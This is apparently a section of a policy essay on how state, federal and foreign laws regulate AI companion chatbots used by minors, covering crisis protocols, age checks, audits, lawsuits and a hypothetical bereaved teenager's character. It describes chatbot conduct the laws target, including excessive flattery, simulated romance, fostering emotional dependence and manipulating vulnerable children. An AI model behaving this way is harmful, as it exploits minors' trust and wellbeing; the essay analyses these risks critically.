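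California seems to have left a gap in its rules for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, but its own rules on notices, breaks and content start six months later. The general crisis protocol remains in force throughout.

### Notices and crisis protocols

Nearly all the new state laws require a notice that the user is talking to AI, according to the law firm Orrick's overview, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has required a similar notice since August 2026, unless it is obvious that the user is talking to AI. This duty is the easiest to meet, but it is probably among the least useful for users attached to a character, who mostly know already that it is AI.

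Crisis protocols matter more. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a section of state law, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a referral when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". Neither law sets a minimum detection rate. When Leah's traveller says she won't need a return ticket, an operator could argue that Leah herself has not expressed suicidal thoughts.

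Adam's Law also requires operators to act when they find a credible and imminent threat. Under the final text, which appears on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), they must either notify a linked parent, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a helpline. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the final text lets them use the helpline instead. A service could therefore help Leah without exposing her to parents who would react badly.

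That protection is weaker after an injury. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, and this clause has no exception for an unsafe parent. The operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which limits its ability to protect privacy by deleting old chats.

### Sexual and manipulative content

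When operators know a user is a minor, SB 243 requires them to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written sexual scene between a teenager and a character seems to fit neither description.

Adam's Law covers many of the behaviours that earlier sections linked to attachment. Operators that admit minors will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

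- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child;
- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discouraging breaks, or conversations with a suitable adult;
- using excessive flattery.

Role-play makes some of these rules hard to interpret. If Ines falls in love with Leah's traveller, the romantic interest is in a fictional person, but the child is reading and answering the lines. A strict reading of the ban on claiming emotion would rule out most characters, as would a strict reading of OpenAI's ban on implying a body.

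The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a manipulative character without the Act having to list forbidden remarks, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm.

### Breaks and memory

SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. By his sixth week, Sam, the bereaved 15-year-old, was spending about three hours a day with Ines. If he split that time between the afternoon and the night, he might never see a reminder. Adam's Law would limit him to one hour at a time and two hours in total, unless a parent with a linked account changed the setting.

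The same law requires memory between conversations to be off by default. Operators can provide it to users aged 16 and over if their controls stop the memory from reinforcing or extending risky topics. Sam is too young for that exception, so a stored note about his father's death would not reach Ines the following week unless his parent allowed it.

The law exempts information needed for a child's safety, so a service may be able to keep a note that stops Ines from asking about Sam's father as if he were alive. How much a service can keep under this exemption is unclear.

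### Age checks and bans

Most state laws protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, their age. Adam's Law removes the advantage of not knowing. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain how the checks should work:

1. The phone or computer collects the user's age when someone sets up the account.
2. When the user opens a chatbot app, the device tells it whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult.
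3. If no signal is available, as when someone uses a web browser, the operator must establish the age in another way. Draft regulations allow face estimates, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but reject an age that the user merely states.

With the device's age signal, most users don't have to send a passport to every app, but the signal is accurate only if the correct age was entered at the start. Colorado's law will also require age estimation, and it covers any publicly available conversational AI service.

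Australia already requires AI companion services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm, under industry codes that took full effect in March 2026. The eSafety regulator enforces the codes, and courts can impose large fines.

A complete ban for minors remains a proposal in the United States. California came close in 2025 with AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred children from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm, according to the legislature's analysis (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). Newsday reports that James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, called the veto "deeply disappointing", while the industry argued that the bill would have taken away useful tools such as AI tutors.

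Adam's Law may lead some operators to ban minors anyway. An operator that excludes minors has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but avoids nearly all the other duties. For a small companion app, excluding minors will probably be cheaper than building parental controls and redesigning its characters.

### Reports, audits and who must pay for them

Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use, and the state will publish the data. But readers can't tell from the number of referrals how many users needed one and didn't get it, which was the central question in OpenAI's dispute with Common Sense Media.

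The risk assessments under Adam's Law should be more informative. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits minors must document how it evaluated and addressed the possible harms. An independent auditor must check compliance by 2029, or before launch for later products, and then every two years. The public will see only a summary.

Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, but it probably covers most dedicated companion apps, including those with almost no safety staff. Outsiders already test the large companies that are most likely to face an audit.

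Private individuals can sue small companies as well. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law lets a child or parent sue over failures in crisis protocols, default settings and content limits, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Orrick notes that individuals will also be able to sue in Oregon and Washington.

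### Which systems the definitions reach

California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, whether or not the company markets it as a companion. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the law to cover some general assistants. ChatGPT playing Ines with its memory on would seem to qualify.

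According to *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, New York's definition refers to remembering past interactions and sending unprompted messages. It may therefore not cover an assistant with its memory off. Washington's definition could be too broad. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that it may cover a chatbot that an ordinary company uses to build brand loyalty.

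| System | Does California's definition cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Replika or a similar companion app | Yes |
| A general assistant playing a character | Probably, if it can sustain a relationship |
| A video game character | Not if it can discuss only the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex |
| A smart speaker | Not if it can't sustain a relationship and is unlikely to provoke emotion |
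| A model that a teenager runs at home | Unclear, because there may be no operator |

The exemption for games could give developers a reason to make characters change the subject when a player says he wants to die. Suppose Sam says this to Ines, a shopkeeper in a fantasy game. If she can talk to him about it, the game may lose its exemption. A game could avoid the problem by pausing and displaying a helpline outside the conversation.

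Companies have pushed for exemptions. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a commission that advises Virginia's legislature, reports that many advocacy groups stopped supporting SB 243 after industry won exceptions for smart speakers and video games. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are still trying to shape state rules to exempt key products.

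JCOTS argues that lawmakers should stop separating companion chatbots from other chatbots, because the risks come from the underlying models and design features that both share. Neugnot-Cerioli's case for judging systems by their behaviour supports the same conclusion.

The regulator Ofcom explained in 2024 that Britain's Online Safety Act covers sites where users share the chatbots they make, which would include a site of user-made characters. A chatbot that only talks privately to one person could fall outside the Act, although the government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

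No definition solves the problem of a teenager running a downloaded model on a home computer, where no company sees the chats, checks the user's age or receives an alert. A state could try to hold the model's publisher responsible, but whether publishing a file makes someone an operator is untested.

### Mirrored backstories

None of the laws described here mentions a character whose life story resembles the user's. Adam's Law comes closest, because it prohibits a chatbot from claiming that a special relationship lets it understand a child. The table shows how the law's rules apply to four remarks Ines might make to Sam.

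| Ines's remark | Likely result under Adam's Law |
| --- | --- |
| "After all we've shared, I understand you best." | Prohibited, as a claim of special understanding |
| "I'll be sad until you come back." | Probably prohibited, as a claim to have emotions |
| "My father died when I was 15 too." | No specific rule, though a court might treat it as a claim to be human |
| "For me it never got any easier." | No specific rule, unless it amounts to encouraging suicidal thoughts |

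The law could stop a character from making clinging remarks but still let it express despair and claim a bereavement like the minor's. Turning off memory prevents only one of the ways a character's backstory can come to mirror the minor's.

The required risk assessment might not reveal the problem either. An operator can assess a comparable set of chatbots together, so it may never examine Ines separately. The operator must also consider severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child". A despairing character might do little harm to an ordinary 15-year-old but a lot to one whose father has just died. Unless courts take the child's circumstances into account, the standard could fail to protect the minors who most need it.

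China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would have prohibited services from imitating the relatives of elderly users, and such a rule would be at least as relevant to a child who has lost a parent. The draft would also have required a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companions, and a human to take over when a user talked explicitly of suicide.

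### What the Garcia ruling decided

Families can also sue under older laws, as Megan Garcia did after her son's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, largely rejected the companies' request to dismiss her lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Courts had previously rejected lawsuits that blamed songs, films and games for suicides. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count.

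Conway also allowed product liability claims, which let people sue over defective goods. She treated the app as a product when the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not when they concerned the ideas expressed in it. Under that distinction, a memory system that copies Sam's loss into Ines's past looks like a design defect, but Ines's remark that grief never eases looks more like an idea. A real case would probably involve both.

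The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow her. Because the parties settled in January 2026, no appeals court considered her reasoning and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

### State lawsuits and federal action

State officials can also sue without a chatbot law. JCOTS lists a Kentucky case accusing Character.AI of using addictive design to hook minors, and a Pennsylvania case about a character called Emilie who posed as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it led consumers to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise.

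Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has decided these claims. Cases about misleading promises may be easier to win than cases about a death, because a state can show that an advertisement was false without proving what caused a suicide.

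At federal level, Congress has passed no law that specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) pointed out on 30 November. JCOTS gave the status of the main bills in August:

| Bill | What it would do | Status in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GUARD Act | Ban minors from AI companions and require age verification | Introduced |
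| SAFE BOTs Act | Require AI notices, break reminders and crisis policies for minors, fund a four-year study, and block state laws on the same matters | Introduced |
| KIDS Act | Require AI notices, crisis resources and break reminders after three hours | Passed by the House |

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The federal SAFE BOTs Act could reduce protection in some states, since its three-hour reminder might replace California's two-hour daily limit.

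The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and limit the companions' effects on children. The orders demand information and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. In August, Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) listed no findings from the inquiry.

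### What the law should require

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their products and publish the results. The duty's main advantage is that it can cover dangers legislators didn't think to list, such as mirrored backstories. Companies also couldn't abandon it as they can a voluntary promise.

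Earlier drafts of Adam's Law contained a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks (CalMatters bill history, 2026), but the final version doesn't. The problem with such a duty is that it's vague. With so little research on mirrored backstories, one company could argue that the harm was unforeseeable, while another might remove every bereaved character to be safe.

Ambrose prefers specific duties combined with parental controls, partly because families differ and partly because nearly a hundred state bills could produce conflicting rules. Ambrose praises the emphasis on parents in the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would let them set time limits and turn off notifications. With specific duties, a small company also knows exactly what to build. Some parents never use parental controls, and Adam's Law reduces this problem by keeping the strictest settings on until a parent changes them.

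Supporters of a ban can reply that both approaches rely on companies to prevent subtle harms, which they often fail to do in tests, while a ban requires only an age check.

Free speech is a serious objection to bans and content limits. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and held that interactive stories deserve the same protection as books. A rule that stops a character from expressing grief or love to a 17-year-old also restricts fiction. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, so a free speech challenge could succeed even if a model has no rights. JCOTS considers it too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds. Limits on memory may be easier to defend than limits on what a character says, because they regulate how the product works.

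The privacy objection to age checks also applies to laws that require them, because a duty to verify ages may lead companies to collect more data about the minors the laws protect. The device signal reduces this privacy risk but doesn't remove it for people who use a browser.

JCOTS proposes relying less on age. Every chatbot would start with little flattery, no romance and few human-like features, and users would need an account to turn on the more intimate functions, which would be off by default for minors. Sam would keep some protection after his 18th birthday, and so would a grieving adult who never changed the settings. Adults would have to opt in to a devoted companion, and a teenager who lied about their age could still do the same.
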